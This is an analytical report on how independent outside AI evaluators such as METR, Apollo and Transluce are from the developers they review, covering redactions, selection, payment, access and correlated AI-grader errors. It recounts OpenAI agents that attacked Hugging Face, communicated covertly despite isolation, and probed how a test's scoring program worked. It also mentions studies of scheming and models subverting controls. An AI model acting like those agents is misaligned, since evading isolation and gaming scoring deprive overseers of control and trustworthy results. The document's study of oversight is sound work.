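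METR's earlier pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI was less heavily redacted. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. The subject may explain much of the difference, since knowing what makes research faster is more useful to a competitor.

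The removals also limited the debate that followed, because Ord could see and criticise only the test scores. His argument might or might not hold against the full report, and Shlegeris's reply amounted to asking readers to trust METR about the rest. This differs from the selective sharing in the tobacco models, because METR published an unwelcome conclusion. But readers could not assess most of the grounds for that conclusion, and METR itself wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

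### Did METR correct Anthropic?

Around the time of the two reports, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner traces how one paragraph of its prospectus changed.

On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's reports came out on 5 November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

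These events could be read as outsiders correcting Anthropic. The company publicly denied a doubling in August, outsiders investigated, and five days after they published, it declared its own threshold met. Anthropic must also have read METR's findings before 5 November, because it had redacted them, so METR could have influenced even the change of 2 November.

But other explanations fit the dates equally well. Anthropic and METR may have changed their views because they were looking at the same new data. Anthropic had privately thought a doubling plausible before METR's eleven-week review had properly begun. New models finished training in July, September and October, and including the newest ones raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to tell investors about risks, whatever its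 evaluators think.

One way to separate the two is to look at where METR and Anthropic drew different conclusions from the same evidence, as they did over the August report. Both had the private figures. Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was "less than a factor of 2", while METR concluded that the public text "overall understates" it. METR corrected an understatement of the kind one would expect from a developer inclined to reassure. Without METR, the public would probably never have learned of the 1.97 figure.

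The November determination, by contrast, depends on forecasts of models that did not exist in July, and nobody has shown that Anthropic would have judged those forecasts differently without METR. METR probably made it harder to delay the announcement, but that is a guess. So the review most clearly affected what the public knew, and there is less evidence that it changed what Anthropic believed.

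There is even less evidence of changed conduct. At this threshold, the policy calls for recording all critical AI-development activity and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and models. Anthropic also aims for its internal testers to find more ways round its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined, which would give a rare direct comparison of insiders with outsiders. As of 12 November, the company had told investors only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. McCandlish had promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis and new security measures within weeks. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

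### Whether METR had expected the acceleration

Mowshowitz claims that METR's team started with comfortable assumptions similar to the developer's. He writes that the team "did not expect substantial acceleration" and found its own result surprising. If he is right, the case is a warning about shared bias as well as an example of correction.

Rodriguez gives no source for the claim about METR, and the forecast he cites next came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, not METR. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and has since said that he was seriously wrong. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt's colleague Shlegeris now puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

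The record of METR's own staff is mixed. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that AI had plausibly more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but he noted that others at METR disagreed. He based his estimate on figures on Anthropic's code, and it covered researchers' output, which Anthropic's policy distinguishes from the overall pace of progress. In the following weeks, METR published notes by other staff on whether AI research could accelerate itself and whether discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and cybersecurity had sped up, which suggests that the organisation was unsure of the answers.

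So METR was divided, and some of its staff probably expected less than they found. If so, these outsiders were more sceptical of a large speed-up than Anthropic was in its private report, the reverse of the usual picture of a lenient developer and a strict critic. Access to data changed their minds more than any difference in outlook did. A sealed, dated forecast from each METR researcher before 12 August, of the kind proposed in the previous section, would show exactly how far their views moved.

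The two groups' errors may also have been correlated by the end. METR worked closely with two Anthropic researchers whom it considered the best informed at the company about measuring the speed-up. They collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR could hardly have understood the material so quickly without them, but it would probably have missed anything they overlooked. The experiments on court experts suggest that a briefing can influence a reviewer who has no loyalty to the side that gives it. In a few cases Anthropic also withheld information that it considered too sensitive, so METR could not check everything it asked to see.

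### Earlier reviews of Anthropic's arguments

METR's first review of this kind, in October 2025, examined Anthropic's argument about sabotage, which was that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that led to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, as well as its internal review. METR agreed with the rating in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

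The questions METR asked during its review may have been more useful than its verdict, because they helped Anthropic notice miscommunication among its own staff about how its training methods might affect attempts to monitor a model's written reasoning. Teams in a company may each assume that another team has checked something, and an outsider who has to ask all of them can discover that none has. But METR added that its practices would not withstand a developer that was trying to game the review. It relied on Anthropic to answer truthfully, as reviewers of an internal argument often must.

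METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic revised it during the review, between 11 February and 3 March. This time the reviewers could go beyond what Anthropic chose to supply, because they also had METR's own measurements of how long a task the model could complete and preliminary results from tests METR had not released. In March, METR also tested Anthropic's internal monitoring.

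METR's harshest verdict, in May 2026, was that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Anthropic planned changes in response to METR's criticism. METR took them into account in an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but did not change its verdict.

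METR's verdict means that the report alone should not have reassured readers. It does not mean that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, because an inadequate argument can still have a true conclusion. Anthropic engaged with the criticism and revised its text, which is part of what Longino asks for, but METR still found the case too weak. By then, Anthropic had been selling the model for about three months.

Across these reviews, METR never told Anthropic that a model was much more dangerous than the company believed. It objected to how Anthropic had supported its ratings, described its uncertainty and applied a threshold. This may be because Anthropic's ratings were about right, or because METR relied on much of the same evidence and the same assumptions about how a catastrophe would happen. The reviews cannot show which explanation is right, because a rare event will probably not happen even if a "low"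 rating understates its risk.

### Recommendations that OpenAI refused

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed how OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss for harmful uses, and OpenAI kept an unusually detailed record of its response to their advice. In the 2025 gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reported that it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. It acted on nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent and two of the other ten.

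Some of the changes improved the experiment itself. OpenAI added training material on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, created a new troubleshooting test whose answers the model could not have seen in training, and replaced an outdated virology test. Other changes only clarified the text, for instance about how much money and skill OpenAI assumed an attacker would have.

It also explained why it refused the three remaining urgent recommendations:

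- The reviewers wanted OpenAI to give the model a stronger set-up, with several attempts at each task, across all the tests. OpenAI had tried this on some of them and expected little gain from repeating the rest.
- They wanted it to stop using one set of laboratory questions to decide whether a model had reached its "High" danger level, because the questions covered real troubleshooting poorly. OpenAI replied that the questions still provided useful evidence, and that broadening its criteria so close to launch was impractical.
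- They wanted it to allow for refusals by closed models when comparing gpt-oss with them. OpenAI answered that such refusals had been rare in earlier testing.

The second refusal is the most troubling. The reviewers had challenged the developer's standard as well as its measurement, and Longino thinks a community must be open to criticism of its standards. The objection may have been wrong, but a launch date doesn't show that it was, and OpenAI could have reconsidered the question for its next model. It was also a mistake to save effort on elicitation.

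The review improved OpenAI's method, but OpenAI still concluded that the retrained model fell short of "High". The review may have made that conclusion more trustworthy, and readers can judge the exchange for themselves from the list of recommendations OpenAI declined. Anthropic's redacted reports make this harder.

### Biological safeguards that were not running

Reviewers can miss a false premise in an argument if everyone takes it for granted. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that until April 2026 the classifiers had not run on one channel, its contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious thing in the report, although most of the press led with the misalignment rating. Anthropic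 retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but to no higher than "low".

SecureBio reviewed the report's biological chapter. Biologists are well placed to judge whether a model's answers would help somebody make a weapon and whether the classifiers block the right questions. They are less likely to discover that an engineer has left a channel unprotected, because that requires access to the company's systems and a reason to look there. British and American government testers had also examined versions of Anthropic's safeguards, but testers can measure how well a filter works without learning where it is switched off.

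The gap lasted eleven months, and Anthropic had not noticed it earlier. Shared bias may not have been the cause, since an ordinary oversight would produce the same result. Still, any argument about risk that relied on the classifiers during those months was based on something partly untrue. A reviewer could guard against this by picking a few factual claims in a risk report at random and asking for the logs behind them, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings.

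### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR and Redwood Research then investigated the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI prepared its own technical report. All three published their findings on 26 August.

The accounts agree that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. METR investigated and reported that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR thought they were trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

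This difference affects the remedy. If the agents had only wanted the answers, OpenAI could reduce the temptation by storing them somewhere safer. But agents trying to learn how a scorer works may attack any system that might reveal this, so hiding the answers would not be enough. METR's interpretation relies partly on what the agents wrote while they worked, which is an imperfect guide to the causes of their behaviour. Outsiders can still usefully ask what the agents wanted, because a company under public pressure has an obvious reason to focus on how they got out and how to keep them in.

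Because the reports appeared together, they do not show whether the investigators told OpenAI anything its own staff had missed. The first outsider to notice the attack was its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

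## How far evaluators differ from the teams they check

An outside evaluator can expose a developer's hidden assumption only if she doesn't share it. Evaluators and developers can start from different beliefs, as when METR began reviewing the pace of Anthropic's research and some METR staff apparently expected less of a speed-up than Anthropic did. The direct way to measure how far their assumptions differ would be to give developers' safety staff and outside evaluators the same questionnaire, but nobody appears to have done this. The available evidence concerns things that probably correlate with shared assumptions, such as where evaluators used to work, which harms they study and which tools they use.

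### Careers on both sides

Many senior evaluators used to work for the companies they now evaluate. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a critical essay on LessWrong, lists several examples. METR's chief executive worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The UK AI Security Institute's chief technology officer led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, became head of AI safety at the US government's testing institute, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. People also move the other way. The LessWrong essay mentions an Apollo employee who left for Google DeepMind.

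The essay's writer advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and wants funders to stop supporting evaluation organisations. The writer argues that evaluators who share developers' culture will worry about the same failures and test for the same things. The writer also argues that evaluators with friends at AI companies will want their verdicts to look reasonable to those friends, and that evaluators who may want a job at OpenAI have a reason not to offend it.

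These examples come from a critic and mostly concern senior people, so they don't show what share of evaluators have worked for developers. Former employees may disagree with their old employer, and some probably left for that reason. They also know where a safety team is likely to cut corners. The prospect of a future job with a developer is a clearer problem, because it gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient whatever she believes.

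One reader replied to the essay that expertise is scarce, and that financial regulators hire from Wall Street for the same reason. The reader thought critics should judge evaluators by their decisions, not their associations. Another objected to the essay's point that a senior American official had shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive nine years earlier. The essay's writer answered that weak evidence is still evidence. A shared house is weak evidence about one person's judgement, but many such ties across a field of a few dozen organisations are more worrying, because there may be nobody left who would notice an assumption that everyone in the field shares.

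How much overlap between evaluators and developers is unavoidable depends on the task. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in the safety of advanced models is inside the companies that build them, but evaluators, cybersecurity firms and audit firms already have much of what independent verification needs. Virologists and security engineers can learn most of their trade without working for an AI company, but training large models, which some elicitation requires, is harder to learn elsewhere. An evaluation team could therefore include a few former developers and recruit most of its staff from outside AI companies.

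The American institute shows that an evaluator can be distant from developers without being independent. In April 2026 the White House removed the institute's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had spent much of his career in government science and resigned after three months, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. By November the institute had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Officials without industry ties may share fewer assumptions with AI companies but more with whichever government is in power.

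### Which harms each side examines

People with similar backgrounds may also agree too readily on which dangers to test for. Kalkar and colleagues complain that plans for independent verification concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. They want evaluators to examine everyday uses too, such as screening job applicants, and warn that a field that works on developers' terms is open to "industry and ideological capture".

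The LessWrong essay makes almost the opposite complaint, that evaluators avoid talking about human extinction. It reports that a search for the word "extinction" on evaluators' websites returned no results for the UK institute, two for METR and one for Apollo. This is a crude measure, since an organisation can study catastrophic risks without using the word. The two criticisms are compatible, because evaluators could be neglecting both the ordinary harms that developers find unimportant and the extreme ones that developers find awkward to discuss.

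In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues compared what developers and outsiders report about seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They read 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They scored each source on each subject from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

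The scores measure detail, not quality, and the gap in scores probably exaggerates the difference between developers and outside evaluators. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside papers by subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, along with public leaderboards. A paper found by searching for work on bias will seldom score zero for bias, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out.

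On some subjects, outsiders make up for what developers choose to leave out. They often gave the most thorough accounts of bias, unequal performance and sensitive content. Developers reported less about bias and environmental impact over time, although they had shown in earlier reports that they could measure emissions. The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies omitted environmental figures to avoid looking bad.

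Developers and outsiders both neglected the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned them, and outsiders hardly covered them. Even outsiders who care about this subject can't report how many labellers a company hired, or in which countries, unless the company tells them. Outsiders also concentrated on popular American and Chinese models, so less prominent models received little attention from anyone.

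Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations by the UK institute, METR and Apollo because these cover other dangers, such as biological weapons. Their results therefore show that outside researchers as a whole study different harms than developers do, but not that the same is true of the evaluators developers invite in before a release, who are the ones with a chance to change it.

### Where evaluators work and whose equipment they use

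An evaluator with different assumptions also needs the means to act on them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint tests conducted in 2024 and 2025 by an international network of ten government institutes. In each test, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Neither Canada nor Kenya, the only African member, has a documented role in running models in any of the three. Canada is a rich country, so national income probably isn't the whole explanation, though the records don't show whether either country chose its role.

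In the July 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, a good example of outsiders adding risks that others had left out. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the test, and according to the published reports, a lead institute ran the Kenyan tasks and scored them with its own tools. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's researchers were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the graders. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of labour caused the mistakes.

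They also studied 12 projects that evaluated AI for African languages or settings, and judged the African participants highly independent in only two. One was a Ugandan speech-recognition project with a foundation grant, and the other was run by a South African team that used its university's hardware and volunteer labellers. Uhura, a test of science knowledge and truthfulness in African languages, was more typical. An African research community designed it, but translated the questions from English tests and used free credits from OpenAI to run them on models including OpenAI's own.

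Projects that designed their own tests but depended on other people's computers were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The 12 projects are also not a representative sample. Still, the Uhura case shows how an evaluator's different background can fail to affect her results. If she has only enough credits to run a translated test once, she will mostly measure what its original designers thought important.

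### Whether a tester's background changes what she reports

Some experiments have directly tested whether evaluators' backgrounds affect their judgements, mostly of offensive content. In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people try to provoke a model into hateful or stereotyped statements about particular groups. When members and non-members of the targeted group judged the conversations, members were more likely to say that the model had broken the rules. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) found that judgements of AI-generated images also varied with raters' demographic backgrounds, and that the size of the variation depended on the kind of harm.

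There is no independent measure of how offensive a statement is, so a group that flags more isn't necessarily more accurate. But a developer whose raters all come from one group will consistently miss what another group would flag.

These results may not carry over to tests of dangerous abilities. An attack program works or fails regardless of who runs it, so a tester's ethnicity or gender should matter less than her training. Her background could still affect which attacks she tries and whether she thinks an odd result needs checking. Researchers could study this by giving the same test records to former employees of AI companies and to equally skilled people who had never worked for one, then comparing what each group flagged.

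### Shared tests and AI graders

Evaluators with nothing else in common can make the same mistakes if they use the same tests. Developers publish some of these tests. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that holds long simulated conversations with a model and scores its behaviour. An outsider who runs Petri without changing it adopts Anthropic's scenarios and scoring criteria. OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Researchers at Qhala in Kenya criticised it and proposed alternatives, but Adan and colleagues note that the Qhala researchers could not put their alternatives into practice without infrastructure that others control. Shared tests do let readers compare one company's models with another's.

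Developers' safety teams and outside evaluators also both use AI models as graders, because a large test produces more transcripts than people can read. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, Claude Opus 4 graded the conversations. An outside evaluator might use another company's model for a second opinion, but this adds much less than one would expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. In one set of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when their makers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines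 AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that, across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also found that graders favour models that resemble them. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, acting as grader, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The bias remained after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy. Hiding a model's name from the grader, as Anthropic usually did in 2025, probably wouldn't remove it, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model will mark that mistake correct.

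Kim and colleagues found that a grader that knows less than the model it marks underrates that model, because it rejects right answers to questions it would have got wrong itself. Suppose a new model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a grader that knows the answers to 70% accepts only answers that match its own. The two can match on at most 70% of questions by both being right and on at most 10% by both being wrong, so the new model can't score above 80%. If the developer and the outside evaluator both use graders like this, both will underestimate a dangerous ability. Tests with an answer key avoid this problem.

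### How much agreement between graders is worth

The newest figures come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had AI graders pick the better of two responses and compared their picks with trusted labels. Ten graders built from small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent graders by the variance formula for correlated evaluators. Leading models were more accurate, but their errors were more correlated. On a general set of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56.

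On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, the leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, but their errors stayed highly correlated.

| Graders | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent graders | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65% |
| All six | 68% | 0.41 | 2.0 | 67% |
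| All six and five small open models | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71% |

Using leading models from different companies didn't reduce shared errors on the general questions. Their error correlation was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. Adding weaker models that made different mistakes provided more independent evidence, much as a less promising method can help a community of chemists in Kitcher's example, but it didn't reliably improve the final verdict. The mixed group's lead on the safety questions is small for a sample of 300, and on the general questions the three leading models did better without the weaker ones.

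Correlated errors also make agreement look more convincing than it is. Suppose a developer and an outside evaluator use two different leading models, each wrong on 29% of safety comparisons, with an error correlation of 0.6. The chance that both are wrong is

0.29² + 0.6 × 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.21

When there are only two responses to choose from, two graders that are both wrong must pick the same one. These two would therefore agree on 84% of comparisons, and a quarter of their shared verdicts would be wrong, only slightly less often than the 29% of verdicts that one grader alone gets wrong. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only 59% of comparisons, but just 14% of their shared verdicts would be wrong. A reader who saw only the agreement rates would probably put more trust in the pair that agreed more often, even though its shared verdicts were less accurate.

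Changing the type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when given more computing effort. The paper covers only two decision models and can't separate the possible causes, which include similar training, a tendency to avoid top marks, and disagreement among the human raters whose marks served as the standard. If rater disagreement is the cause, some of the shared errors may not be errors.

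Hossain and colleagues recommend checking graders against a small set of trusted examples to learn how accurate each one is and which mistakes they share. A developer and an outside evaluator could do this by having human experts mark a random sample of the transcripts, as long as the experts don't all come from the same few organisations as the safety team.

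## The terms on which evaluators are chosen, paid, given access and allowed to publish

Outside evaluators who see things differently from a developer's safety team can correct its biases only if the terms of their work allow it. A developer's bias can re-enter an evaluation through the choice of evaluators, their pay, their access and the limits on what they may publish. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced terms for outsiders to work inside the company. By then, four American states had passed laws on independent checks of AI systems.

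### Two standards for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators use it largely as a standard for disclosing their working conditions, as SecureBio did when it reported how little time it had with GPT-6 Astra. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to document its own conditions by the same standard. AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can refuse its conditions and still find someone to evaluate its model. The evaluator can then at least tell readers which conditions the developer refused.

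*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and anyone moving between a company and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of its contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, so evaluators helped to write rules that they would have to follow. Some of those rules would be against their interests, since a cooling-off period would stop them hiring straight from a developer's safety team.

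The paper also defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. At the highest level, they can rule out that the company materially deceived them. Brundage and colleagues place the best practice of the time at level 1 and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

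These levels measure how much an auditor relies on the company's word, not whether she shares its assumptions. If OpenAI's hypothesis about laboratory skill and biological weapons is wrong, an auditor who shares it could read every company document, reach the highest level and still make the same mistake.

### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported in October that experts thought this threatened the evaluators' independence. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI picked METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a research lab that studies what happens inside models.

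So far neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have picked evaluators for their leniency. METR said publicly in May that one of Anthropic's arguments was inadequate, and Anthropic later gave it more access. Mowshowitz, who criticises the terms of OpenAI's agreements, calls all four organisations good picks.

The risk that an evaluator will go easy on a company is greater in later rounds, when the company decides whom to invite back. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI runs for six weeks from early December. They intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while OpenAI is still deciding how much access to give it for the second. A lenient report would be the safer way to secure the follow-up, though Transluce may well write a harsh one anyway.

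OpenAI must also review and approve each member of Transluce's embedded team beforehand, and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check people who will handle its unreleased models, but the same check could keep out a well-known critic without anyone outside learning why. Requiring the company to justify each rejection to a neutral body would preserve the security check and make it harder to exclude people for being critics.

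The ban on shopping matters more than it may seem. Suppose a developer's safety argument is faulty, and three qualified auditors would each wrongly approve it 30% of the time. A developer that has to accept one of them at random gets its approval 30% of the time. If it can sound out all three before signing a contract, and their errors are independent, it can find a lenient one with probability

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66

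All three auditors are honest and competent by the usual measures, and the public sees only the one who signed.

### Who pays

Kalkar and colleagues distinguish developers that agree to an evaluation from those that commission and pay for one. Paying creates a conflict of interest, but in both cases the developer sets the terms.

Some evaluators now refuse fees. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR has roughly $71 million in funding commitments and refused payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator with that much money from other sources can displease a developer without putting its finances at risk.

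An evaluator who takes no fee has no income to lose from a critical report, but she still needs access to the developer's models, and the developer can deny it next time. Refusing fees therefore weakens the incentive to please a developer without removing it. Donors could also bias an evaluator in the other direction. If they gave money because they fear a catastrophe, she might find it awkward to report that a model is harmless. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, which suggests that this pressure has not stopped it from reaching reassuring conclusions.

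The independence of commercial evaluators is harder to judge. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture evaluates Anthropic and also does other business with it. Such a large consultancy is unlikely to depend on income from one AI company, so Accenture can plausibly claim to meet Anthropic's rule. But the people who manage its other business with Anthropic would have reason to dislike a damaging report from their colleagues. Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies whose books they audit. AI evaluators could follow a similar rule, or at least publish what they earn from each developer.

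Goodfire's tie to OpenAI is unusual. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its investors know that OpenAI might be willing to pay that much again. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's new role looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

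Apollo Research's tie to OpenAI comes from shared research. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several earlier projects with OpenAI, including joint tests of training that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine the controls on them. Its staff know where to look because of the earlier work, but that work could also lead them to overlook the same things as the OpenAI researchers they worked with. Disclosing payments would not reveal this problem.

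### What evaluators get to see

OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a month after Anthropic announced its three tiers of access.

| Arrangement | Scope and length | Access to systems and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations, such as one chapter of a risk report | Limited | Only with Anthropic's approval |
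| Anthropic, second tier | Intermediate | More information than the first tier | No approval needed; evaluator can publicly dispute redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and practices; ongoing, with six METR staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Similar to the second tier |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models subvert controls; four months, with six Apollo staff | Agreed models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff contacts | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain |
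| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models; researchers whom OpenAI has approved | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader second assessment is not yet agreed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI's redactions |
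| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics think these agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

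OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This is more access than OpenAI has usually given outsiders. Apollo, for example, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and will now have four months with code, training data and intermediate checkpoints.

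The access OpenAI gives evaluators in its pilots still falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to play down its own project, writes that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the pilots to its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman pledged. OpenAI has probably met those commitments, and a later phase could still bring the access Altman described.

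Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that OpenAI gave each assessor different terms, which makes their reports hard to compare. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

A list of approved contacts can keep a problem hidden even if nobody draws it up for that purpose. Suppose five of a company's 100 safety staff know about a problem, and an evaluator interviews ten people. If she picks them at random from all 100, she has a 42% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If she picks them at random from a list of 50 that happens to include only one of the five, the chance is 20%. OpenAI lets Apollo suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, but Apollo would have to know whom to ask for.

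Staff also have to feel able to speak. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety employees who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the company said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigators' technical contact and now thinks OpenAI wants to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to, given Altman's promise.

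The public cannot judge who was right about the dismissals. A company must be able to enforce confidentiality, even on its safety staff, and the three dismissed employees have an obvious reason to view OpenAI's plans unfavorably. But whether or not OpenAI had good cause, employees who watched the dismissals may now tell evaluators less. Written rules about what staff may tell an embedded evaluator would protect both sides. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

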